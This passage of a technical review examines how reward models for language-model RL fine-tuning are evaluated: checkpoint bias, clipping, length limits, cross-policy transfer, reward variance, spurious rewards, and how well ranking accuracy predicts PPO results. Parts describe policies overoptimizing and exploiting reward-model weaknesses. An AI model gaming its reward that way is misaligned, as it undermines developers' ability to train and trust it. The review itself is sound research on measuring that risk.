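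The bias cancels when the evaluator subtracts one reward model's score from the other's, provided both get equally many checkpoints with equally noisy measurements and neither policy changes much between checkpoints. If one run saved twenty checkpoints and the other crashed after five, the longer run has an advantage of 0.7σ. The bias also remains in a comparison with the starting policy, which the evaluator usually measures once. In practice the bias is somewhat smaller than these figures, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and answer the same test questions.

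The noise can be large, though. Fakoor and colleagues tested one saved policy twice on 15 problems, with 16 answers per problem. It gave 73 correct answers in the first test and 58 in the second, which followed a revision of the testing code. They don't know why the results differed. For another set of results, they tested the checkpoint they judged strongest in each run. In their clipping comparison, this was iteration 40 for one run and iteration 50 for the other three.

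An evaluator can fix the inflated score by choosing the checkpoint on one half of the test prompts and reporting its score on the other half. But the evaluator still uses the true reward to choose the checkpoint. A reward model whose policy collapses just after its peak gets the same score as one whose policy peaks equally high and stays good, and a developer who can't see the peak would much rather have the second.

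### Clipping, length limits and other settings

Ahmadian and colleagues found that turning off clipping made no meaningful difference to PPO, but Fakoor and colleagues found one case where the clip value had a very large effect. The second group trained two policies with GRPO on mathematics problems at three clip values. A clip of 0.2 limits the change in a token's probability to 20% in either direction. The table shows the training reward at the end of each run, which is the share of answers a program marked correct.

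| Policy | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.4 | Clip 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 0.196 | 0.467 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.263 |

Each figure comes from one run. The differences for the smaller policy could be due to chance, but the drop from 0.514 to 0.196 is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

Clipping had an effect because one program generated the responses and another did the training, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Without that mismatch, there would in principle have been nothing to clip, because the algorithm used each batch of responses for a single update and the policy hadn't changed since it wrote them. Whether the clip value matters may therefore depend more on the software and the starting policy than on the reward. These runs used no learned reward model, so they can't show whether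 clipping changes a ranking of reward models. However, an evaluator who used the first policy with a clip of 0.2 might find that no reward model helped much and wrongly conclude that they were all equally poor.

Limits on response length can change the apparent effect of training from good to bad. In the same runs, Fakoor and colleagues cut off responses at 1,024 tokens during training, then tested the larger policy on competition problems with two different length limits.

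| Token limit in the test | Before training | After training, average of three clip values |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 21.7% | 38.1% |
| 16,384 | 61.8% | 37.6% |

The trained policies did about equally well under both token limits. The untrained policy usually writes well over 10,000 tokens when allowed to, so the shorter limit cut off most of its answers before it reached a solution. As a result, training appeared to improve scores by 16 points under the shorter limit and reduce them by 24 under the longer one. An evaluator who compares reward models under a short limit may mostly be measuring which one teaches the policy to finish within it.

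Sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, affected whether training collapsed. With the smaller policy, GRPO collapsed when it generated training responses at a temperature of 0.6 but not at 1.2. With the larger policy, it collapsed at both. Other settings seem to matter less. Ono and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 16 and got final win rates of 26.2%, 21.0% and 23.2%. These rates differ by less than the standard deviation across repeated runs at the middle setting, which was 5.4 points.

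Neither study varied the learning rate on its own. A higher rate moves the policy further in each step, so with a fixed number of steps it should act partly like longer training. The schedule also matters, because a short test of a reward model reproduces the beginning of a long run only if it follows the long run's schedule. Fakoor and colleagues planned their low-precision runs for 500 iterations, with the rate rising over the first 50, but the GRPO run ended at iteration 45 and the other at iteration 35, so neither reached the maximum rate. In a run planned for 45 iterations, the rate stopped rising after 4.

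### Who gets to tune the settings?

An evaluator can tune the settings separately for each reward model, tune them once on a reference reward model, or leave them at their defaults, and this choice can determine which reward model scores best.

Tuning the settings separately for each reward model shows what each can do for a developer who has the time and the true-reward measurements to find its best settings. In the three-response example, X's true reward never exceeds 0.384 at any β, while Y's approaches 1 as β approaches zero, so Y wins easily. Separate tuning requires many runs. The earlier example of five reward models, three values of β and five seeds took 75 runs, and trying three clip values as well would take 225, or 3,150 GPU-hours at 14 per run. Separate tuning also inflates the scores in the same way as choosing the best checkpoint, so the evaluator should train again with new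 seeds at the chosen settings and report only those runs.

When Ono and colleagues compared training methods, they chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model. This is a fair way to find out how well each method can perform, but developers without a gold model would have to choose settings another way and could get worse results.

Tuning once on a reference reward model shows what would happen if a new reward model replaced the old one in an existing recipe. This is often the practical question, but the comparison favours reward models that resemble the reference. If the evaluator tunes β on X, the best value is about 0.88, and X beats Y by 0.38 to 0.35. If the evaluator tunes β on Y and tries nothing below 0.25, the best value is 0.25, and Y beats X by 0.57 to −0.59. When the scores are first put on a common scale, Y wins whichever one is used for tuning, so it is worth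 rescaling before tuning. Rescaling won't help with reward models like P and Q, which need different amounts of optimization for reasons other than their units.

Leaving the settings at their defaults takes the least compute, but it shows only which reward model does better under those settings. Defaults aren't neutral, because someone tuned them on another reward model and policy. The result is still useful to a developer who will train with the same defaults, but anyone else has reason to repeat the comparison at a second β, as Malik and colleagues did, before relying on the ranking.

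## Does a reward model that trains one policy well also train another well?

A reward model that trains one policy well does not reliably train another well. In an experiment with 17 reward models and one starting policy, the reward models that ranked responses best improved the policy only slightly, possibly because they were built from a different language model than the policy. An experiment with several policies gives more direct evidence, since one reward model clearly beat another on one policy and clearly lost to it on a second.

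### Seventeen reward models, one starting policy

Malik and colleagues started their PPO experiment from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy that averaged 54.1 on the benchmark tasks. The 17 reward models differed in the language model they were built from, their preference data and their training settings. On RewardBench 2, the team's benchmark, a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores about 25.

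The preference data came from two collections. The Tulu collection, which also supplied the prompts for PPO, has 270,000 pairs, some of which include responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself. The Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs from other datasets.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data including the Tulu collection | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
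| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score (72.9) also gave the best result under best-of-16 (56.4), but under PPO it gave 54.5, only 0.4 points above the starting policy. Among the 14 reward models with unflipped labels, a higher benchmark score tended to go with a worse PPO result (correlation −0.72), although the benchmark correlates at 0.87 with best-of-16 results over a larger set of reward models.

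Some of the reward models were trained with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data, so they form matched comparisons. The next table gives their PPO results.

| Preference data | Tulu 3 8B SFT base | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 59.5, 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Skywork | 58.5 | not tested |

Changing only the base model lowered the result by 3.5 points with the Tulu data and by about 5 with both collections. Changing only the data, from Tulu to Skywork, lowered it by 1.4 points. The first two differences are too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but the third could be chance. All nine reward models in the first group beat all five with a different base or different data. If the grouping made no difference, this would happen once in 2,002 times, but that probability is valid only if the experimenters chose the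 groups before seeing the results.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The two base models are closely related, since both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and use the same tokenizer. If the conclusion is right, even a difference this small is enough to make a reward model train a policy badly.

However, an experiment with one starting policy can't show that a mismatch caused the poor results, because the Llama-based reward models might train every policy badly. To find out, someone would have to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same reward models and see whether the ranking reverses.

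The best-of-16 results are evidence against a general defect in the Llama-based reward models. Those results used responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same policy that PPO started from, and the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among them. The problem therefore seems to involve training the policy. These reward models may have given the policy's likely responses such similar scores that it learned slowly, or they may have inaccurately scored the new responses it produced as it changed. In a separate test, reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, so a Llama-based reward model may also have rewarded Llama's style over better answers.

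The gap could also come from a difference in the scale of the scores. Malik and colleagues trained again on these reward models with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and report that the gap remained, but they give no separate figures. In the exact solution to the training objective, this change is equivalent to multiplying every score by 1.54. The check therefore makes a small difference in scale an unlikely explanation, but doesn't rule out a large one.

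### What the plateau at 60 means

The nine reward models in the first group gave nearly equal results, although their benchmark scores ranged over 19 points. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 60.7. One run per reward model is not enough to conclude that all nine are equally good or that the one at 60.7 is the best.

The nine results have a standard deviation of 0.39 points. *Bringing Value Models Back* reports about the same variation between repeated GRPO runs with one unchanged reward. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.4 points, results from nine equally good reward models would span 1.2 points on average, which matches the observed range of 59.5 to 60.7.

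Malik and colleagues report no repeated policy seeds, so the run-to-run variation in their set-up is unknown. The closest they come to a repeat is two pairs of reward models with identical listed recipes. Policies trained on one pair scored 59.5 and 60.3, and those trained on the other scored 54.5 and 55.8. The reward models within each pair also have different benchmark scores, so they were trained separately, and the gaps include variation from that training. Together, the two pairs suggest a standard deviation of about 0.8. On this very rough estimate, there is no reason to think the nine results differ by more than chance.

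Reporting the best checkpoint may also make the results look more alike. In the earlier example of ten equally good checkpoints, the highest measurement varies 0.59 times as much between runs as a single measurement does.

Single runs therefore rank these reward models unreliably. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.4, comparing two reward models with one run each gives the right order 76% of the time if their true scores differ by 0.4 points, and 60% of the time if they differ by 0.15, the average gap between adjacent reward models in the ranking of nine. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 112 runs per reward model. Each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, so doing this for all nine would take about 770,000 GPU-hours, compared with 55,000 for the whole project.

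If the nine policies are equally good, the shared data, the starting policy or the choice of tasks may be limiting their scores, rather than the reward models, because the DPO policy trained on the Tulu data reached 60.3 without a separate reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model can't answer factual questions if it never learned the facts, however good the reward model is.

Training a policy on the true reward would help settle the question. If that policy also reached only 61, the nine reward models would have an average normalised drop ratio of about 0.87, and a better reward model could add little. If it reached 70, the ratio would be 0.38, and the nine would share a substantial weakness. Harder tasks or a different starting policy might then separate them. Until someone runs such a test, the plateau shows only that this experiment couldn't distinguish the nine reward models.

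### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues offer a theory, based on reward variance, of why the best reward model depends on the policy. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over one policy's responses to the same prompt.

A simplified policy shows the idea. Suppose there is one prompt, no KL penalty, and a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible response. Raising a response's logit makes it more probable. Gradient training changes the logit of response y at the rate

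π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score. The average score then rises at the rate

Σ π(y)² (r(y) − V)² ≤ Σ π(y) (r(y) − V)² = reward variance

If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the variance of the scores is close to zero. The objective is then nearly flat around the current policy, so the average score hardly changes. The true reward also changes slowly, at a rate no higher than the standard deviation of the reward model's scores times the standard deviation of the true rewards.

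This argument covers only one moment, and training could in principle speed up later. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't do so quickly. For a given gain in average reward, the training time needed is at least

C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The average is over the training prompts and the starting policy's responses. The result holds whether the gain is in the reward model's score or the true reward. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises the lower limit on training time tenfold. The constant C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the policy's outputs react to changes in its parameters.

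The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from sampled responses. It also gives only a very loose minimum time, because C includes division by eight times the square of the maximum response length, or about 2.1 million for the 512-token responses in the experiments. The theorem is useful for showing how reward variance matters, but not for predicting how long a run will take. It also doesn't directly cover GRPO, which rescales the scores.

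Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can rank every response correctly and still have almost no reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it much faster. The inaccurate model gives one good response a high score and the rest low scores, and it ranks the rest mostly in the wrong order.

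The theory also explains why the best reward model can change with the policy. Suppose responses A and B are equally good. Reward model R gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, while reward model S does the same for B. If a policy writes the top-scoring response with probability p, the reward variance is 4p(1 − p). For a policy that writes A 30% of the time and B once in 10,000, the variance is 0.84 under R and 0.0004 under S, so it learns much faster from R. A policy with the two probabilities swapped would learn much faster from S.

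These last two results assume the simplified policy with a separate logit for every response. In a real language model, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones, which could help training find responses the policy rarely produces. The results also show only that such reward models exist, not that developers often end up with them.

### Reward variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train the language model Pythia-2.8B against each of seven reward models. They built five of these from preference pairs labelled by a gold reward model, varying the share of pairs written by the starting policy. The other two were the gold model itself and a version of it with the scores shrunk on half of the prompts.

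| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, partly shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

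The experimenters first divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts and responses. The gold model's variance of 0.256 therefore means that only about a quarter of the variation in its scores was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and the policy can't learn from that.

The true reward rose slowly under the shrunken gold model because of that model's low variance. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model produced a higher true reward than training on the unshrunk gold model. With longer training, the true reward under learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The normalised drop ratio can therefore exceed 1 in a short run for a reason other than chance, since training on the true reward isn't always the fastest way to raise it.

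After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The published rank correlations are possible with six reward models but not with seven, so these figures seem to cover every model in the table except the unshrunk gold model. With only six models, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

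The five learned reward models rank in the same order by accuracy on the policy's responses as by reward variance. Only the artificial gold model breaks this pattern. The experiment is good evidence that low variance can slow training, but it doesn't show how much variance matters among reward models that people would use in practice.

The Pythia experiment suggests one reason why the Tulu data worked better than the Skywork data for Malik and colleagues. The Tulu pairs include responses from the starting policy, and in the Pythia experiment such pairs gave higher variance and better accuracy on the policy's responses. This can't explain why the Llama-based reward model did poorly, since it was also trained on the Tulu data.

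### The same reward models on different policies

The best test of whether a ranking transfers is to train several policies on the same reward models. Razin and colleagues did this in their experiment comparing RLOO with GRPO, and two of the four reward models switched order depending on the policy. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B beat RM-Tulu-V2-8B by 0.027 standard deviations under RLOO and 0.020 under GRPO. For Pythia-1B SFT, RM-Tulu-V2-8B did better, by 0.025 under RLOO and 0.034 under GRPO. Each of the four gaps is at least about four times its standard error. This pair was picked after seeing the results, but the reversal appears separately under each algorithm, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Switching between RLOO and GRPO never reversed a ranking this clearly.

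Choosing a reward model by its results on a different policy would have reduced performance moderately. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best of the four reward models for Llama-3.2-1B SFT under RLOO. A developer who chose it for that reason and then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would have got the worst of the four results, 22% below the best. With Pythia-1B SFT, the result would have been only 2% below the best.

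Whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family doesn't fully explain these results. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best reward model for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but for Llama-3.2-1B SFT it was no better than two Gemma-based reward models. Choosing a reward model from the policy's family may be a sensible default, but it doesn't replace testing on the policy itself.

High reward variance wasn't enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies, and training on it gave the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but it was inaccurate and never gave the largest rise in true reward. A reward model has to spread out the scores of the policy's responses and rank those responses roughly correctly.

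### Errors that slow one policy and help another

Reward variance summarises all the scores on a prompt in one number. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a paper from April 2026, instead examines whether each individual error slows the rise in true reward, and classifies errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training moves the policy towards the bad response |
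| A bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
| A response gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually benign | Training makes the response less likely anyway |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign for a while | The response has little influence on training |
| A mediocre response that the policy often writes gets a low score | Can be beneficial | The policy doesn't get stuck on it |

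The beneficial case follows from the logit formula above. Suppose a policy writes the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time, and one of many bad responses, each rare, the rest of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the policy's average reward is −0.62. Training on the true reward raises the mediocre response's logit at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, compared with 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response. The mediocre response's logit rises so much faster that the best response's probability falls at first.

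Once the policy almost always writes the mediocre response, its average reward is close to 0.8. The best response is then only 0.2 points above average and very rare, so learning nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, the average becomes −0.98, and the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.020 while the mediocre one's falls slightly. The policy then learns the best response without first settling on the mediocre one. A policy that already writes the best response often would have little delay to avoid, so it would benefit little from the same error.

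*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long, assuming exact gradients, a single prompt and responses that share no features. If the mediocre and best responses resemble each other, learning one may help the policy learn the other, and the delay may disappear.

The proof that errors on rare responses are harmless also holds only up to a chosen training time T. How rare the response must be depends on T, with the required probability shrinking exponentially as T grows, so an error that makes no difference in a short evaluation may ruin a longer run. The proof is therefore consistent with the earlier toy example, in which a worthless response that appeared once in a thousand times took over the optimal policy.

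The best reward can depend on what the policy can already do, as an experiment with rule-based rewards shows. The experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting a response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally likely at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some unequal cases, however, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the initial probabilities didn't fully predict which reward would work better.

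The categories have been less successful at predicting which learned reward model will work best. The same paper trained its four policies on 13 reward models. It changed the usual accuracy measure to ignore wrong rankings when every rejected response scored below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to responses the policy rarely writes didn't consistently help.

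### Gains from random rewards

A policy can also improve when the reward contains no information about quality. In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The random and wrong-answer rewards often gave little or no improvement for Llama and OLMo models.

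Shao and colleagues argue that training brought out something Qwen could already do. The model often wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when they included code. After training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. A random reward does not push the policy in any particular direction on average, so Shao and colleagues attribute the change to GRPO's clipping, which can favour behaviour the policy already shows often.

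In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues questioned these gains, concluding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen MATH-500 during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of them. It couldn't do this for problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, but random and wrong rewards did not.

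The two papers disagree about whether random rewards brought out a useful habit of reasoning or memorised answers. Either way, the random rewards didn't teach Qwen the mathematics. These experiments used simple rules instead of learned reward models, but a learned reward model could get credit for the same kind of gain.

### How much of a gain belongs to the reward model?

A policy's gain from training is a poor measure of the reward model by itself. In the RLOO runs by Razin and colleagues, the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B SFT rose by 0.274 standard deviations with the worst of the four reward models, while that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct rose by only 0.124 with the best. Someone comparing gains from two projects with different starting policies could easily prefer the worse reward model.

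The normalised drop ratio corrects for how much a policy gains from the true reward, but not for how much it would gain from any reward, even a random one. In the Qwen experiment, the random reward has a ratio of 21.4/29.1 = 0.74, which would look respectable for a learned reward model. An evaluator can correct for this by training a control policy on random scores and measuring gains relative to that policy instead of the starting policy. The random reward then scores 0 by definition. The random scores should have the same spread as the real reward model's scores, and the control needs several seeds because random rewards may push different runs in different directions.

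Malik and colleagues have something close to such a control in one of their reward models with flipped labels. It scored 21.9 on RewardBench 2, and between 50.7 and 54.2 on four other measures where guessing gives about 50. The policy trained on it averaged 54.2, almost exactly its starting level. This suggests that PPO alone doesn't improve Tulu 3 8B SFT on these tasks, and that the gain of about 6 points from the best nine reward models came from information in their scores. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the flipped-label model's scores varied enough to change the policy.

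Comparing reward models on the same policy cancels out any gain that the policy would make under every reward, but the remaining difference still depends on the policy as well as the reward models. A developer who plans to train one policy should test the candidates on it. Someone who wants to recommend a reward model for general use needs to test on several starting policies from different families, with repeated runs on each.

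Malik and colleagues suggest that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's data and training method to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Their results fit this advice. Combining both data collections gave 60.4 when they built the reward model from Tulu 3 8B SFT, but 54.5 and 55.8 when they built it from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

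## Can ranking accuracy or best-of-N sampling replace training?

Ranking accuracy can rule out bad reward models without training a policy, but it is a poor way to choose between good ones. Best-of-N sampling shows how well a reward model picks from the responses a policy already writes, which is only part of what matters once training changes those responses. The evidence is limited: four studies comparing benchmark scores with training results used between 6 and 17 reward models each.

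### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

Wen and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They took their ten reward models with flipped training labels and tested all 90 ways of choosing one as the gold model and another as the candidate. The test data came from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and had a preferred and a rejected response for each of 2,733 distinct prompts. They measured accuracy as the share of these response pairs that the candidate and the gold model ranked in the same order.

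The researchers optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model using both PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-N sampling with N = 1,280. They calculated the normalised drop ratio, which is the gain from the candidate reward model divided by the gain from the gold reward model. Accuracy had a Spearman (rank) correlation with this ratio of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

They also tested how well it works to pick the most accurate candidate. For each gold model, they computed the reciprocal of the rank of that candidate's policy. The average was 0.63 under best-of-N and 0.52 under PPO. It would be 1 if the policy always ranked first, 0.5 if it always ranked second, and about 0.31 if the candidate were picked at random from the nine. Choosing by accuracy therefore works much better than chance but often misses the best reward model.

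The 90 pairs contain much less information than 90 separate experiments would. All the PPO results come from ten policies. Model A agrees with model B exactly as often as B agrees with A, so there are only 45 different accuracy values. The label flipping also places the ten reward models along a single line from clean to noisy. A conventional 95% interval for a correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0.46 to 0.73 with 90 independent observations, and from about −0.03 to 0.90 with ten. The real uncertainty is somewhere in between.

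The appendix gives some reason to lean towards the wider interval. It repeats the PPO comparison at four KL penalties and reports correlations of 0.48 with no penalty, 0.50 at 0.01, 0.67 at 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. The first figure should match the 0.61 from the main experiment, which used the same reward models and penalty, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Wen and colleagues think a moderate penalty makes PPO more predictable by keeping it closer to its starting point. This is plausible, but the rise from 0.48 to 0.67 isn't much larger than the unexplained gap. The chance of picking the best reward model seemed to get worse as the penalty grew, with the average reciprocal rank falling from 0.52 to 0.38.

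Flipped labels may also be an easy case for accuracy. In another best-of-N experiment, the reward models were trained on different amounts of data, from a tenth of the training set to all of it. The correlation was much lower than for reward models built from base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar for accuracy to separate them. A developer choosing between a few strong reward models has the same problem.

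### Which test pairs predict best

The best choice of responses to compare in a benchmark depends on the optimizer. Wen and colleagues sampled many responses to each prompt, ranked them with the gold model, and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones, and best predicted PPO results when they compared top responses with middling ones. The proposed explanation is that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish good responses from better ones for more of the run. If so, a benchmark that pairs a sound answer with an obviously bad one mostly tests an ability that matters early in PPO training.

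Which model wrote the responses mattered less. With pairs written by the policy's own starting model, the correlation for PPO was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original RewardBench pairs and 0.53 to 0.60 for pairs from three other models. Resampling the test set moved these figures by around 0.04, so the starting model's lead is uncertain. Under best-of-N, the original pairs gave a higher correlation than any of the four single-model sets.

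More responses per prompt helped slightly. With two responses per prompt, the PPO correlation averaged 0.64 and varied by 0.047 between resampled test sets. With five, it averaged 0.67 and varied by only 0.018. Most of the benefit is in the steadier measurement, and the reason is simple counting. M responses arranged k to a prompt give

(M/k) · k(k − 1)/2 = M(k − 1)/2 pairs

so the same number of responses yields four times as many pairs with five per prompt as with two.

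This saving is smaller if people have to label the pairs. Sorting five responses takes up to seven comparisons and settles ten pairs, so each human judgement yields about 1.4 pairs instead of 1. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and added realistic labelling errors, extra responses still helped a little under best-of-N but gave no significant advantage under PPO. Enlarging the test set beyond about 5,500 responses also brought little improvement.

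Replacing accuracy with more elaborate statistics based on ranks or scores made almost no difference. With five responses per prompt, seven such alternatives had correlations with PPO results between 0.66 and 0.69. Calibration error, which measures whether the score gaps give the right probabilities under the Bradley-Terry formula, had almost no correlation with PPO results (0.06).

Changing the prompts had a larger effect. In the main experiment, the benchmark and the policy used the same prompts, which is rare in practice. The experimenters then had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the benchmark prompts while keeping the policies the same. The best-of-N correlation barely changed, but the PPO correlation fell steadily.

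The reward model's accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts under best-of-N, but 0.15 under PPO. Accuracy on safety pairs correlated better with the PPO mathematics results (0.31). A possible reason is that best-of-N treats each prompt separately, so the reward model's errors on one prompt affect only that prompt. PPO adjusts a single set of weights using all the prompts, so a habit that earns a high score on chat prompts can spread to mathematics. Developers therefore can't rely on a reward model's accuracy at mathematics to predict how well a policy will do at mathematics after PPO.

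### What a given accuracy implies about overoptimization

In one idealised case, accuracy would be all that an evaluator needs. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Wen and colleagues used this model to relate accuracy to overoptimization and solved it numerically, but it has a simple exact solution. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the true reward, the reward model orders a random pair correctly with probability

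a = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

Picking the highest-scoring of N responses then achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from picking the truly best one. The normalised drop ratio of best-of-N is therefore

NDR = sin(π(a − ½))

for every N. Accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85% give ratios of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. Under these assumptions, two reward models with equal accuracy are equally good.

In the measured curves, the true reward hardly fell at any N when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. When the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly all the candidates, including some with similar accuracy. Independent noise can't produce such a fall, so these reward models must have errors of another kind, and accuracy on ordinary pairs counts those errors the same as any others.

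### Human votes on nine policies

In their Chatbot Arena experiment, Frick and colleagues used human votes on nine DPO policies in place of the gold model. They then looked for a cheaper measurement that would have predicted the policies' ratings. They assembled 16,038 earlier votes on pairs of responses from 20 well-known models, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from one model. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports the best-of-K scores, which show how often the response a reward model picked from up to 32 was correct.

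| Reward model | Rating of its policy | Accuracy on human votes (%) | Accuracy when the shorter response won (%) | Best-of-K score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6 | 55.8 | 65.0 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1 | 45.8 | 57.3 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 59.1 | 54.0 | 59.7 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 62.4 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
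| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 56.6 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1172 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 57.4 |

For comparison, the untrained policy was rated 1178. The largest reward model produced the lowest-rated policy.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a reported correlation of 0.77. The figures in the table give 0.71 for accuracy over all prompts, so the 0.77 probably belongs to one category of prompts. Frick and colleagues also tried scoring each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, and the correlation peaked at 0.80. They suggest a policy will exploit whatever the reward model is worst at. The idea is sensible, but nine reward models are too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.77.

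Nine observations can hardly distinguish a correlation of 0.77 from one of 0.3. The 95% interval for 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and even that overstates the evidence, because 0.77 was among the highest of the 49 correlations that Frick and colleagues obtained by comparing seven statistics in seven categories of human votes. If these correlations were independent and none had any real predictive value, at least one would reach 0.77 by chance about 31% of the time. The correlations overlap heavily, so the true probability is lower.

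The correlation also depends on two reward models from the same project, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which have the highest accuracy and produced the two best policies. Without them, the correlation for overall accuracy drops from 0.71 to 0.28. Of the other seven reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B has the highest accuracy, but its policy finished 28 points behind the one trained on InternLM2-7B, whose accuracy is only 0.3 points lower.

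The experiment's main problem is that it has too few reward models, not that the votes are noisy. The policies' ratings have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and each rating has a standard error of about 5, so voting noise would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.96. Narrowing the interval around the correlation of 0.77 to about 0.1 either way would require 67 reward models. At the rate Frick and colleagues achieved, voting on 67 policies would take about 34 days.

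Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that were popular, recent and high on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range. A model with a lower score may also have needed some other strength to become popular enough for inclusion, which by itself can produce a negative correlation within the group. The result is therefore not a reason to prefer low scores, but it does show that RewardBench could no longer help anyone choose among the leading reward models of 2024.

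Some statistics failed to predict the policies' ratings more because of their design than by chance. One was the agreement between a reward model's ranking of the 20 well-known models and the voters' ranking, which had almost no correlation with the policies' ratings across the nine reward models. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the highest agreement, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but was the worst of the nine on individual pairs. Averaging over thousands of responses hides its errors, so it could rank whole models well. A policy in training learns from the score of each response, without that averaging.

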